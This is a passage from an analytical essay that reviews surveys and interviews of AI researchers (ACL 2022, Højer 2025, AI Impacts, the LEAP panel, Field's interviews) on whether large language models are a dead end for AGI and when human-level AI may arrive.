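Part of the error on scaling may be an artefact of guessing. Respondents who have no idea what their colleagues think will tend to choose the middle range, which pulls the average guess towards 50 percent whatever the true figure is. Michael and colleagues raise this possibility, which could also explain the low guess on whether the field focuses too much on scale. It can't explain the guesses on linguistic structure and built-in assumptions, because the true figures were almost exactly in the middle and the guesses fell well below them. In all four cases, respondents thought their colleagues were more enthusiastic about scale, or less attached to older ideas, than they actually were.

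An unrepresentative sample could also have distorted the comparison. Respondents may have pictured a target group with many more people from industry, where scaling had more support. If the real group did look like that, their guesses were more accurate than they seem. But for the guess of 47 percent to be right about all 6,323 researchers, about 49 percent of those who did not take part would have had to agree, nearly three times the rate among those who did. It is much more plausible that respondents overestimated support by less than the survey suggests than that they did not overestimate it at all.

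In *What do philosophers believe?* (2013), David Bourget and David Chalmers found that philosophers also had "quite inaccurate beliefs" about the distribution of opinion in their profession. NLP researchers probably misjudged their field because public discussion in early 2022 centered on very large new models such as Google's PaLM. They heard a great deal from people who were excited about scale and seem to have assumed that these people made up half the field. Their error is a reason to be wary when anyone, even an eminent researcher, reports from experience what "most experts" think about LLMs.

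Some psychologists would go further and treat the gap as evidence about who is right. Suppose a crowd has to name the capital of Australia. Those who know that it is Canberra also know that many people will say Sydney, while those who say Sydney expect nearly everyone to agree. Canberra therefore gets more votes than the crowd predicts, and a rule that picks the "surprisingly popular" answer can beat a simple majority vote. The rule favours the sceptics on the scaling statement, since they made up 83 percent when the guesses implied 53. Michael and colleagues mention the rule but decline to rely on it, because it works best for facts that a well-informed minority already knows and has a mixed record on forecasts. The scaling statement was a forecast about what scaling would achieve by 2100, so nobody in 2022 already knew the answer.

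### Why doubts about language tasks are not doubts about AGI

The 83 percent who rejected the scaling statement are a larger majority than the 76 percent in the AAAI survey, but the two figures don't measure the same thing. The NLP statement covers *any* important problem, so one exception is enough to reject it. A researcher who expected scaled-up models to master translation between major languages, summarise legal documents and answer medical questions might still have disagreed, because they doubted that scaling would work for a language with a few thousand speakers and hardly any written text.

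The statement is also about language technology, not general intelligence. A program could translate and summarise perfectly without being able to run a laboratory or learn a new trade. A system that matched the median person at most cognitive work would count as AGI under some definitions, even if it left a few important language problems unsolved. Someone could therefore doubt that one goal will be reached without doubting the other, though many people probably doubted both for similar reasons.

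The survey also included a statement about AGI, which respondents defined for themselves. Fifty-seven percent agreed that recent work on large-scale models, "such as in language modeling and reinforcement learning", was a significant step towards it. Only 17 percent accepted the statement on scaling, so at least about 40 percent must have believed that large models were bringing AGI closer but that scaling up existing techniques would not be enough even for language. (The figure is approximate because slightly different numbers of people took a side on each statement.) This combination of views, which the "dead end" headlines leave out, was common among NLP researchers in 2022.

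A third result bears loosely on the stagnation claim. Thirty percent expected an "NLP winter", meaning a fall of at least half in funding and jobs, within ten years, and 62 percent expected one within thirty years. Only 7 percent agreed more than weakly with the ten-year forecast. Those who expected a winter did not necessarily think the technology would stall. As Michael and colleagues point out, they may have expected a few rich companies to take over the work, or NLP to merge with the rest of AI.

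### Understanding and linguistic structure

The field was split almost evenly on two older disputes. One was whether language models can understand language. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language, the patterns in which words occur, could never learn its meaning. In the survey, 51 percent agreed that some text-only model, with enough data and computing power, could understand language in a non-trivial sense. Agreement rose to 67 percent for models that also learn from images or other data.

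The split depended heavily on who answered. Sixty-one percent of respondents in the United States agreed with the statement about text-only models, compared with 31 percent in Europe, and 58 percent of men agreed, compared with 37 percent of women. Weighting each region by its share of ACL's members would have put the total at around 46 percent, though this is a rough calculation of a kind the team avoided. Opinion was probably close to evenly split, but a slightly different set of respondents could have put either side ahead.

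Later writers have overstated the result. *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization*, a 2023 paper on how models represent concepts, cites it as evidence that half of "the artificial intelligence community" attributes understanding to LLMs, while the other half considers it an illusion. The survey sampled only NLP researchers, and its statement was about what some model could do in principle, so a respondent could agree with it and still think that no model of 2022 understood anything.

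Respondents also disagreed about linguistic structure. Half thought that solving some important problems would require representing it explicitly, such as with diagrams of a sentence's grammar, and 51 percent thought it would require strong built-in assumptions designed by experts, a category that included symbolic systems. Sixty-one percent thought it likely that at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 would draw clearly on findings from linguistics or cognitive science. This surprised Michael and colleagues, because the most-cited systems of the day hardly did so. Many respondents apparently expected the trend towards general-purpose networks to reverse.

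These opinions were only loosely related. People who thought text-only models could understand language were more likely to see progress towards AGI (a correlation of 0.42, where 1 would be a perfect match) and less likely to think linguistic structure necessary (−0.38). The team found a dimension running from enthusiasm for scale to opposition, but it explained only 11.7 percent of the variation in the answers. Most respondents did not fit neatly into a camp for or against LLMs.

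### Before ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, five months after the survey closed. Liam Dugan, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, had read the survey at that year's ACL conference. Dugan told Quanta Magazine that the results showed a linguistic side that distrusted LLMs, a middle group, and a "completely crazy side" that expected scaling to lead to general intelligence. Dugan had dismissed the last group before ChatGPT came out. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI recalls that problems that a large share of researchers were working on disappeared in a day.

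The survey therefore can't show what NLP researchers think now. Later advances don't necessarily refute the 83 percent, either. By the time the paper appeared at ACL in 2023, Michael and colleagues could point to GPT-4 and to further gains from more training data, but they also noted that the best models relied on new techniques as well as scale. Someone who had denied in 2022 that "established existing techniques" would be enough could fairly say that developers had since added others. Those who expected large models to improve little further do look wrong, but the survey had no statement that would identify them.

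### The 2025 survey on intelligence

Two years after ChatGPT's release, Højer, Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues in Copenhagen asked researchers a different question, whether LLMs are intelligent. For *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025), they collected 303 complete responses between November 2024 and January 2025. The largest groups of respondents came from NLP, machine learning, neuroscience and computational linguistics, and others came from cognitive science, philosophy and psychology.

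Højer and colleagues recruited respondents through social media, their own contacts and seven mailing lists. In an invitation to one list, they worried that researchers might be changing how they wrote because they misjudged what other researchers believed, a problem the 2022 survey had found. Because the invitation was open, the number of people invited is unknown and there is no response rate. Four in five respondents worked or studied in academia, and most were in Europe or North America. People interested in the word "intelligence" were presumably more likely to reply.

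Twenty-nine percent of respondents agreed that current LLM-based systems are intelligent, and 3 percent agreed strongly. Their answers to two other questions suggest part of the reason. More than 80 percent counted generalisation, adaptability and reasoning among their criteria for intelligence, and between 54 and 59 percent thought that current systems lacked each of them. When respondents marked which of several entities they considered intelligent, current LLM chatbots ranked between ants and amoebas.

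Opinions varied by field and seniority:

- *Field.* About 86 percent of computational linguists and 73 percent of those who gave AI as their main field did not consider the systems intelligent. Cognitive scientists and computational social scientists were the most favourable of the larger groups, with about 45 percent agreeing. Researchers in human-computer interaction were more favourable still, but there were only eight of them.
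- *Seniority.* About 77 percent of senior researchers disagreed. Among postdocs about 48 percent agreed, and among students about 56 percent.

Senior researchers may be less likely to choose "intelligent" because they have watched earlier waves of enthusiasm fade, or because they are attached to methods that LLMs displaced. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, but a sample of students alone would have produced a majority for "intelligent".

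Højer and colleagues also compare their results with those of 2022. Only 36 percent of their respondents listed understanding among the things that current systems lack, which the researchers read as a change from the earlier even split. The comparison is shaky because the questions differed. In 2022 people had to take a side on what a text-only model could ever do, whereas in 2025 they ticked boxes for what existing systems were missing. Forty-seven percent didn't tick "embodiment", even though ChatGPT has no body, so an unticked box may just mean that someone didn't want to commit.

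### "Not intelligent" and "dead end"

The 71 percent who would not call current systems intelligent were describing the systems of late 2024. A person who expects LLMs to become AGI by 2035 could consistently have given the same answer, because that expectation implies that they are not AGI yet. Someone else might call a chatbot intelligent because it solves unfamiliar problems, yet think that its design can never be extended to do everything a person can.

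Several respondents objected to the yes-or-no format. One wrote that LLMs have broader knowledge and better command of language than any earlier system, but that no threshold separates the intelligent from the unintelligent. We can't infer anything about the technology's prospects from whether that person answered yes or no.

Respondents also judged whether future systems "based on similar technology" would meet their criteria if current ones did not. Forty percent agreed and 60 percent disagreed. Sixteen percent disagreed strongly, compared with 31 percent for current systems, and the differences between fields and career stages were no longer statistically significant. Of the questions in either survey, this one is closest to the "dead end" claim. A majority were sceptical, but the majority was smaller than in the AAAI survey and well short of a consensus.

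It still leaves the sceptics' reasons open. "Similar technology" is as vague as "current paradigm", and some sceptics may have been ruling out consciousness, which 35 percent of respondents included in their criteria but which AGI, defined by the work it can do, wouldn't need. Bender was much clearer, telling Quanta Magazine of the field's shift towards chatbots as all-purpose solutions, "I believe it to be a dead end." Neither survey let respondents agree or disagree with that view.

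The respondents' research goals make it even harder to treat their answers as a judgment on how to reach AGI. Respondents could choose any number of goals, and 72.5 percent chose adding to scientific knowledge, while 58.1 percent chose making useful technology. Only 16.2 percent chose creating technology that meets their own notion of intelligence, and Højer and colleagues suspect that even this figure is too high, because people with this goal had more reason to take part. This group was also more likely than the rest to consider LLMs intelligent, now or in future. They may know more about what LLMs can do, or they may have chosen the goal because they already believed it was achievable.

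## Surveys that ask when human-level AI will arrive

The largest surveys of AI researchers ask when machines will be able to do everything people can do. They say little about how. It is tempting to read a late date as a vote against LLMs and an early date as a vote for them, but neither conclusion follows. The chance that LLMs and their close relatives get to AGI by some year *t* is the product of two other chances:

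P(the current paradigm reaches AGI by *t*) = P(AGI by *t*) × P(it came through the current paradigm, given AGI by *t*)

Surveys of dates measure the first factor on the right-hand side, while the dispute over dead ends is mostly about the second.

A survey that asks only for dates would record the same answer from two researchers who both give AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2047, even if they disagree about whether it will come from LLMs. One might think that if AGI arrives by then, there is a 90 percent chance it will have come from improved LLMs, which implies a 45 percent chance that improved LLMs will lead to AGI by 2047. The other might put the chance that it will have come from LLMs at 10 percent, which implies only a 5 percent chance.

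The current paradigm can't be more likely to reach AGI by 2040 than AGI is to arrive by then, but the same limit applies to every rival method. If experts give AGI a 20 percent chance by a certain year, a system built around a world model also has at most a 20 percent chance by that year. A late forecast is therefore evidence that experts doubt how fast the whole field will progress, but not that they doubt LLMs more than other methods.

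The second factor also depends on *t*. A new kind of system takes time to invent and scale up, and more than five years passed between the transformer's publication and ChatGPT's release. If AGI came within three or four years, it would almost have to come from something close to today's methods. If it came in 2090, the field could have changed its methods several times by then. So someone who sees a real chance of AGI very soon implicitly gives the current paradigm a real chance of producing it, but someone who expects AGI late could hold any view of LLMs.

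### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, led surveys of machine-learning authors in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results of the last two. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published it in October 2025, but researchers answered the later survey in October 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release and before the first reasoning models.

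The team e-mailed the 2023 survey to people who had published the previous year at any of five major AI conferences or in one leading journal. It went to 18,459 working addresses and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15 percent. The 2022 survey went to a random half of the people who had published at two of those conferences, and 738 of them, or 17 percent, responded.

These response rates are low, but unlike in the AAAI survey, respondents could not choose which themes to answer questions on. AI Impacts assigned most questions at random, and in 2023 an average of 96 percent of the people who saw a question answered it. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so people with strong opinions about AGI had little extra reason to respond. The team also paid respondents $50 for about 15 minutes' work, after a pilot showed that payment increased participation.

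Grace and colleagues then looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. The share working in industry was only 61 percent as large among respondents as among non-respondents, so this survey also underrepresents the companies that build the largest models. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were less likely than average to take part. That probably had little effect on the results, because forecasts did not differ significantly by citations or years in the field. Respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia, however, expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than the rest.

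Only 7.6 percent of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when such AI would arrive. The team takes this as a sign that enthusiasts and alarmists did not dominate the sample, which seems right. It also means that most respondents gave dates for something they had not thought about at length.

The survey calls its main milestone high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and defines it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asked respondents to consider what would be feasible, regardless of adoption, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. "Every task" includes surgery and installing the wiring in a house. The definition doesn't specify a method, so an LLM, a symbolic program or something nobody has yet thought of would all count.

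Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average reached 50 percent. That year is not necessarily when the typical researcher expects HLMI, though news reports tend to treat it that way. If half the respondents gave HLMI a 90 percent chance of arriving by 2047 and the other half gave it 10 percent, the average would be 50 percent, even though no respondent gave a probability near 50 percent.

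| Survey | Responses on HLMI | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 259 | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 461 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

A separate team led by Baobao Zhang ran a similar survey in 2019, with 524 responses from 2,652 invitations and a slightly looser definition ("every or almost every task"). It also produced a forecast of 2060. The forecast hardly moved for six years, then came forward by 13 years between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023. The wider sample in 2023 does not explain the shift, because authors from the newly added venues gave almost the same date as those from the original two.

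ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared between the two surveys and probably caused most of the change. That would suggest that the researchers who moved their dates earlier saw LLMs as progress towards machines that can do everything, which would be hard to reconcile with the replacement claim. But LLMs also brought a lot of money and talent into AI, and a researcher might have expected these to speed up the discovery of a different approach.

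The average forecast in October 2023 also gave HLMI a 10 percent chance by 2027, about four years away. That left little time to invent a replacement for LLMs and build it at full scale, so most of the 10 percent presumably reflected the methods of 2023 and whatever developers could add to them. Respondents as a group gave the existing approach a small chance of reaching a very high standard very quickly, which would be surprising if the profession considered it a dead end.

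### How the wording moves the date

AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to one of two forms of the HLMI question. About half named the years by which the chance would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. The others were given fixed periods, such as 10 or 20 years, and supplied the probabilities. The two forms are logically equivalent, but people who named years put the 50 percent point 17 years away, in 2040, while people who supplied probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057.

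The last column of the table above shows a much larger discrepancy. Other respondents (774 in 2023) estimated when every *occupation* would be fully automatable, again counting only what was feasible. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job. Yet the 50 percent date for occupations was 2116, 69 years later than the date for tasks. The gap also exceeded sixty years in 2016 and 2022.

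Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue undisturbed, but that difference seems too small to explain a gap of seven decades. They also note that people who answered the question on occupations had first estimated when truck drivers, shop assistants, surgeons and AI researchers would be automated, and had then thought of a job likely to be among the last automated. Picturing a surgeon at work may bring to mind difficulties that people overlook when asked about "every task".

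A third, less direct estimate came from asking respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they joined it. Extending each person's rate of progress in a straight line gave a median of 19 more years. Members of the same profession, answering in the same three weeks, produced estimates of 17, 19, 34 and 93 years for roughly the same thing.

The direction of change is more trustworthy than any single date. Among people who received the fixed-probability version, the shift between 2022 and 2023 was far too large to be due to chance, and even the later of the two HLMI dates in 2023 was earlier than the combined forecast from 2022. Comparing the two surveys largely cancels out a framing effect present in both, but the effect remains when someone quotes 2047 on its own. Even the ceiling in the two-factor formula is therefore uncertain. In 2023, respondents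 gave a 10 percent chance of full human-level performance by 2037 when asked about occupations, and a considerably higher chance when asked about tasks.

Smaller polls give similarly rough dates. At a workshop on AGI at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2024, 37 percent of the participants polled expected AGI to take more than 20 years. These participants presumably attended because AGI interests them. Like the larger surveys, the poll does not show how they expected AGI to be reached.

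### What researchers thought had driven progress

One part of the AI Impacts survey comes closer to the question of method. Respondents considered five inputs to AI progress over the previous decade: researchers' effort, the falling cost of computing, work on larger training datasets, funding, and better algorithms. For each, they imagined that the field had had only half as much and estimated how much progress it would have lost. (For the cost of computing, they imagined that it had fallen about half as far on a logarithmic scale.)

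Cheaper computing came out as the most important of the five, but respondents thought that all of them had contributed substantially. The answers varied widely. More people than the team expected answered 0 or 100 percent, which suggests that some had misunderstood the question.

The result doesn't show support for scaling, because the question covered only the previous ten years. A researcher could credit cheap computing with most of the gains in that period and still expect those gains to run out. "Algorithms" also covers everything from the invention of the transformer to a slightly better way of setting a training parameter, so the answers don't distinguish new architectures from routine improvements to old ones.

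The survey has somewhat clearer evidence on the stagnation claim. Sixty percent of respondents in 2023 thought their area had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it, and 17 percent thought the first half was faster. The median respondent had spent five years in the area, so the answers largely compare periods within the years when LLMs took over. Few of these researchers thought in 2023 that progress was slowing, but their answers don't show what they expected next.

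Forecasters who use explicit mathematical models have to assume a particular route to human-level AI, and their dates vary widely with the route. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 review by the research organisation Epoch AI that compared several such models. One that estimates the computing power needed by comparison with biological brains gave a median date of 2052. Another, which assumes that engineers will copy the human brain in software, gave 2064. A third, based on the pace of new insights, gave a date after 3000. Survey respondents may have any of these routes in mind, or a mixture, but the survey form does not let them specify which.

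### Who sits on the LEAP panel

In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks the same people a handful of questions about once a month for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's design and first three waves, in which 339 experts took part: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The same questions also go to about 1,400 members of the public and 60 "superforecasters", most of whom had finished in the top 2 percent of a large forecasting tournament.

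LEAP looks for the kind of expert a government might consult. Ten of the computer scientists are among the 200 most cited authors in AI, and 20 members of the industry group work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Panelists receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, with prizes for accuracy and well-argued reasons. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

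Economists and policy specialists make up 55 percent of the panel. The institute weights the four groups equally in its published averages, so these two still account for half. They may well be better than engineers at judging how regulation, costs and habit slow down a technology. There is less reason to think they know whether a transformer can learn to plan. The panel is therefore better suited to judging the first factor in the formula than the second. But its mix seems to matter little for forecasts of dates and rates of progress, because Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the groups, few of them statistically significant.

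LEAP recruited its experts from a list that eventually held 4,013 people, of whom 280, or about 7 percent, had completed at least one survey. Among those in industry, 57 of 1,640 had done so, or 3.5 percent. Employees of the top AI labs made up 18 percent of the people originally targeted but only 8 percent of the first wave's respondents. People with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which concern about advanced AI is common, made up 14 percent of the target group and 28 percent of respondents.

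The team corrected these imbalances by weighting, and the main results hardly changed. This is only partly reassuring, because weighting makes the few lab employees who answered count for more but can't show whether they think like those who didn't answer.

The panelists disagree a great deal. On questions where they gave a range, about half of the total variation came from differences between people, and the rest from each person's own uncertainty. One expert wrote of a "wide consensus on the rapid evolution of AI", while another called the survey's scenario of rapid progress "unhinged". The first expert was wrong about the consensus, much as the NLP researchers of 2022 had misjudged how much their colleagues believed in scaling.

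### The dispute over the 23 percent figure

The first report of LEAP's best-known early result misstated the question that panelists had answered. In the first wave, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of this scenario and a 28 percent chance of the slow one. They cited the 23 percent figure as evidence that experts expect slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

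Panelists had predicted what percentage of LEAP's panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. They had not given the probability of either scenario. The pseudonymous forecaster and blogger titotal explained why this matters in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and credited Yarrow Bouchard, another writer on the same forum, with spotting the mistake.

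Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 23 percent chance of happening. She expects 90 percent of the panel to say it happened if it does, and 20 percent to say so if it doesn't. On average, she expects a vote of 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20, or about 36 percent. LEAP scores this question by squared error, so answering 36 should also earn her the most. Under a rule based on the absolute size of the error, her best answer would be 20, the result she thinks most likely. The same opinion about AI therefore leads to different answers under the two rules, and neither matches the 23 percent chance she gives rapid progress.

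Readers also cannot infer panelists' beliefs about AI from their answers without knowing what the panelists thought of each other's judgment. If every panelist shared the assumptions above about the vote, an average answer of 23 percent would imply that they gave rapid progress only about a 4 percent chance, on average. If they instead expected 60 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" when it was true and nobody to choose it otherwise, the same answer would imply a 38 percent chance.

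Some of them also probably didn't answer the question as written. The scenario descriptions ran to three and a half pages, with no reminder of the question at the end, and at least one superforecaster later admitted misreading it. The report described the question in two different ways, both wrong. As titotal argues, if the people who wrote the question could confuse it with a simpler one, respondents probably did too.

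The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its paper and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, which now give 23 percent as the share of panelists expected to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the design by arguing that nobody will be able to settle objectively in 2030 which scenario came true, but anyone can count votes. The institute said it needs questions it can score to find out which panelists forecast well. It added that each of its main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that the rest of the report stood, and suggested asking people what they believe before asking how the panel will vote.

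The 28 percent figure for slow progress is the more likely one to be misused in the debate about dead ends, because Murphy and colleagues summarised the slow scenario as a plateau close to current capabilities, which sounds like stagnation. But the scenario's text included household robots that make coffee and load dishwashers in some modern homes. A critic commenting on titotal's article objected that this was far more progress than many experts would predict if someone asked them directly. A panelist who expected AI to stall in 2025 had no lower scenario to choose, and one who expected steady improvement could also have chosen "slow". The figure therefore would not measure belief in stagnation even if it had been a probability.

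### LEAP's forecast for AGI

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the results of the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and asked about AGI by name. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation that is not mainly physical. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour.

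The median expert gave an 80 percent probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert's central estimate for the year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave a probability of 80 percent, and their central estimate was 2047.

The years are easy to misread because they assume that AGI will arrive this century. To account for the possibility that it won't, we have to multiply the probability attached to each year by 80 percent.

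| By the year | Chance, if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | about 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | about 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | about 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

By this calculation, the median expert thinks AGI by 2050 is somewhat less likely than not. The overall chance passes 50 percent in the late 2050s, if we draw a straight line between the figures for 2050 and 2065.

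The products are only approximate, because both inputs are medians taken separately over the panel. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI this century at 50, 80 and 95 percent, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it does come this century, at 50, 30 and 90 percent respectively. The medians are 80 and 50 percent, which multiply to 40 percent. But the experts' own overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 25, 24 and 86 percent, with a median of 25 percent. If their conditional figures were instead 30, 90 and 50 percent respectively, the two input medians would be the same, but the median overall chance would be 48 percent. We would need the individual answers to tell which case is closer to the truth.

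Even as rough figures, these forecasts limit what anyone can conclude about LLMs. If the experts were certain that any AGI built by 2050 would come through the current paradigm, that paradigm's chance of producing AGI by then would be about 40 percent. If they were only 25 percent confident of that, the chance would be about 10 percent. Going by LEAP's experts, then, LLMs will probably not have produced AGI by 2050, but the same is true of neuro-symbolic systems and world models. By 2100, the current paradigm's chance could be anywhere between zero and 80 percent, so the survey doesn't support a conclusion about whether LLMs will eventually produce AGI.

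LEAP's date also seems inconsistent with other forecasts. Sarma and colleagues write that expert forecasts have moved substantially over the past five years, from mid-century towards the near term. The forecasting site Metaculus shows this shift. Its median date for a general AI system fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, according to Grace and colleagues. LEAP's experts still gave a mid-century date in the spring of 2026. Their definition of AGI excludes physical work and allows a high price, so it should be easier to meet than HLMI. Yet machine-learning authors had forecast HLMI for 2047 in a survey two and a half years earlier.

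Part of the explanation may be that LEAP requires a product to be on sale and a majority of the panel to recognise it as AGI. A panelist who expected AGI in 2040, but thought colleagues would argue about it until 2045, should have answered 2045. This is a milder form of the problem with the 23 percent figure. In wave 8, LEAP did at least ask for a probability, but it was the probability of a verdict by the panel. Differences between the groups surveyed may also matter, and nobody has put both questions to both groups.

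Because LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, it can also show whether their views are changing. In waves 1 and 8, panelists rated AI's likely impact on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale. The average among experts who answered both times rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06, and the proportion who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century", comparable to electricity, rose from 38 to 53 percent. Recent events suggest that the panel tends to underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the panel's median forecast for a hard programming test was 33 percent by the end of 2030, and that GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed.

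### What panelists write about architecture

LEAP has some information on the second factor, because panelists explain their forecasts in writing. Wave 8 included a question about what would enable or block AGI by 2040, but the institute's summary reports only the dates. An earlier set of written explanations, from August and September 2025, shows how beliefs about architecture and dates are related.

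In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famously hard mathematics problems. The median estimate was 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. Most of those who gave high probabilities thought incremental improvements to LLMs would be enough, especially in combination with specialised tools such as the proof checker Lean. Those who gave low probabilities often argued that the LLM paradigm could not do it at all. Several wanted "entirely new architectures", and some of them named neuro-symbolic systems.

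Some panelists with low forecasts made the same argument when asked how widely scientists would use AI. They thought AI would need a breakthrough in its underlying architecture before it could help with every part of research. Another low forecaster on the mathematics question wrote that the problem was training. Reinforcement learning needs problems with a way to reward good answers, this person wrote, and nobody had yet created them for mathematics beyond the level of human experts. This is also a doubt about the current paradigm, but a new architecture would not resolve it.

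These summaries use words like "most" and "frequently" without giving counts, so they can't show how many panelists doubt the architecture. A Millennium Prize Problem is also a much narrower goal than AGI. The reasons do show that well-informed people hold both positions. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the same division over AGI itself. Some experts believe that continued scaling of LLMs will suffice, while others believe that AGI will require fundamental paradigm changes.

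Multiplying a group's average chance of AGI by its average chance that the current paradigm will be the route can mislead, because the two beliefs are linked. Suppose that half of a panel trusts LLMs, gives AGI a 40 percent chance by 2039, and gives the current paradigm a 90 percent chance of being the route if AGI comes by then. The other half distrusts LLMs and puts those chances at 4 percent and 20 percent. The averages are 22 percent and 55 percent, and their product is 12 percent. But the first half gives the current paradigm a 36 percent chance of reaching AGI by 2039, and the second half gives it just under 1 percent, so the true average is about 18 percent. The product is too low because people who expect AGI soon mostly expect it from LLMs, and averaging each estimate separately ignores that link.

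For the same reason, multiplying figures from the two surveys does not give the chance that LLMs will produce AGI by 2050. LEAP's 40 percent for 2050 times the 24 percent of AAAI's respondents who did not call scaling unlikely to succeed is just under 10 percent, but the 24 percent is a share of people, not a probability. It also comes from a different group, who answered without assuming that AGI had arrived by any particular year.

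## Interviews with researchers at AI companies and universities

The surveys reached few people at the companies that build the leading models, and most did not ask how respondents expected AI to advance. In a much smaller study, Severin Field, supervised by David Krueger of the Quebec AI institute Mila, interviewed 25 researchers, including some at these companies, in August and September 2025. He asked how they expected AI to advance and whether AI systems will take over AI research itself. The paper came out in March 2026, and *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) added further counts in August.

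### How Field chose the researchers and sorted their answers

Seven of the 25 interviewees worked at frontier companies, which train the most capable models, and four had left such companies. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. The group included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and from Stanford, Princeton and Berkeley. Field chose them to hear a range of views among leading researchers, including contrarian ones, so they were not a random sample. Field also asked each one to name others who might see things differently.

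This approach is good for collecting arguments but can't measure how common they are. Epoch AI used it in 2024, interviewing eight researchers to understand the reasoning behind predictions about automating AI research, which ranged from years to centuries.

Field asked 14 core questions, with follow-ups where they seemed useful. One possible follow-up was whether the interviewee had in mind LLMs, several systems working together or a new paradigm, which is close to the question of whether LLMs are a dead end. But the paper's chart groups interviewees by how clear they thought the path to automated AI research was.

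Field alone devised the categories while reading the transcripts, so the paper has no measure of whether a second reader would have agreed. A language model helped to classify the answers for the charts. The paper's sample prompt, written for a different question, includes each participant's type of employer. If Field used the same format for the question about the path, the model may have classified ambiguous remarks differently depending on whether they came from professors or company researchers.

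### A clear path or a missing idea

The chart runs from a clear path to "unknown unknowns". People at the clear-path end thought steady improvement of existing methods would be enough to automate AI research. Those in the middle saw major obstacles, and one participant spoke of a "quantum leap". "Unknown unknowns" usually refers to problems that nobody has identified yet.

The chart covers 22 people. The six from frontier companies mostly saw a clear path. The seven academics' views varied more, and several named obstacles they thought would require a conceptual breakthrough. The four former frontier researchers had mixed views, while most of the five people from nonprofits and other companies saw major obstacles. Field later counted 21 people who had clearly addressed the question, 12 of whom expected scaling trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers. Only 11 of the 25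 had ever worked at a frontier company, so at least one of the 12 had not.

The paper's main example of the optimistic view comes from a professor, who imagined AI searching through the huge number of choices involved in training and running a model. The professor said of the work that doctoral students do, "I don't see any obstacle to automating them." A doctoral student took the opposite view, saying of ideas that change the direction of a field, "I don't think current language models would be able to do that," partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas those will be.

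One frontier researcher was optimistic because AI can reliably complete increasingly long software tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of these tasks by how long they take humans. The researcher assumed this length was doubling every four months and guessed that five more doublings would bring it to 40 hours. That would take 20 months, or until about the spring of 2027.

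The sceptics mostly pointed to abilities that models lack, which Field lists as memory, creativity, "taste" (a sense of which problems are worth working on) and the ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. Fifteen participants, including some optimists, distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought models could already produce plenty of ideas and the hard part was picking out the good ones. Developers can't easily train a model to do this by reinforcement learning, because they have no answer key for which research directions will succeed.

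Other participants had more practical concerns. Participants named computing power as a limiting factor in 11 interviews and data in five. A chip shortage would slow any method that needs a lot of computing, so this objection is hardly specific to LLMs. Even the sceptical doctoral student expected automated researchers to find much more efficient pretraining methods within a year or two, which is hard to reconcile with the stagnation claim.

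### Why automating AI research is a different goal from AGI

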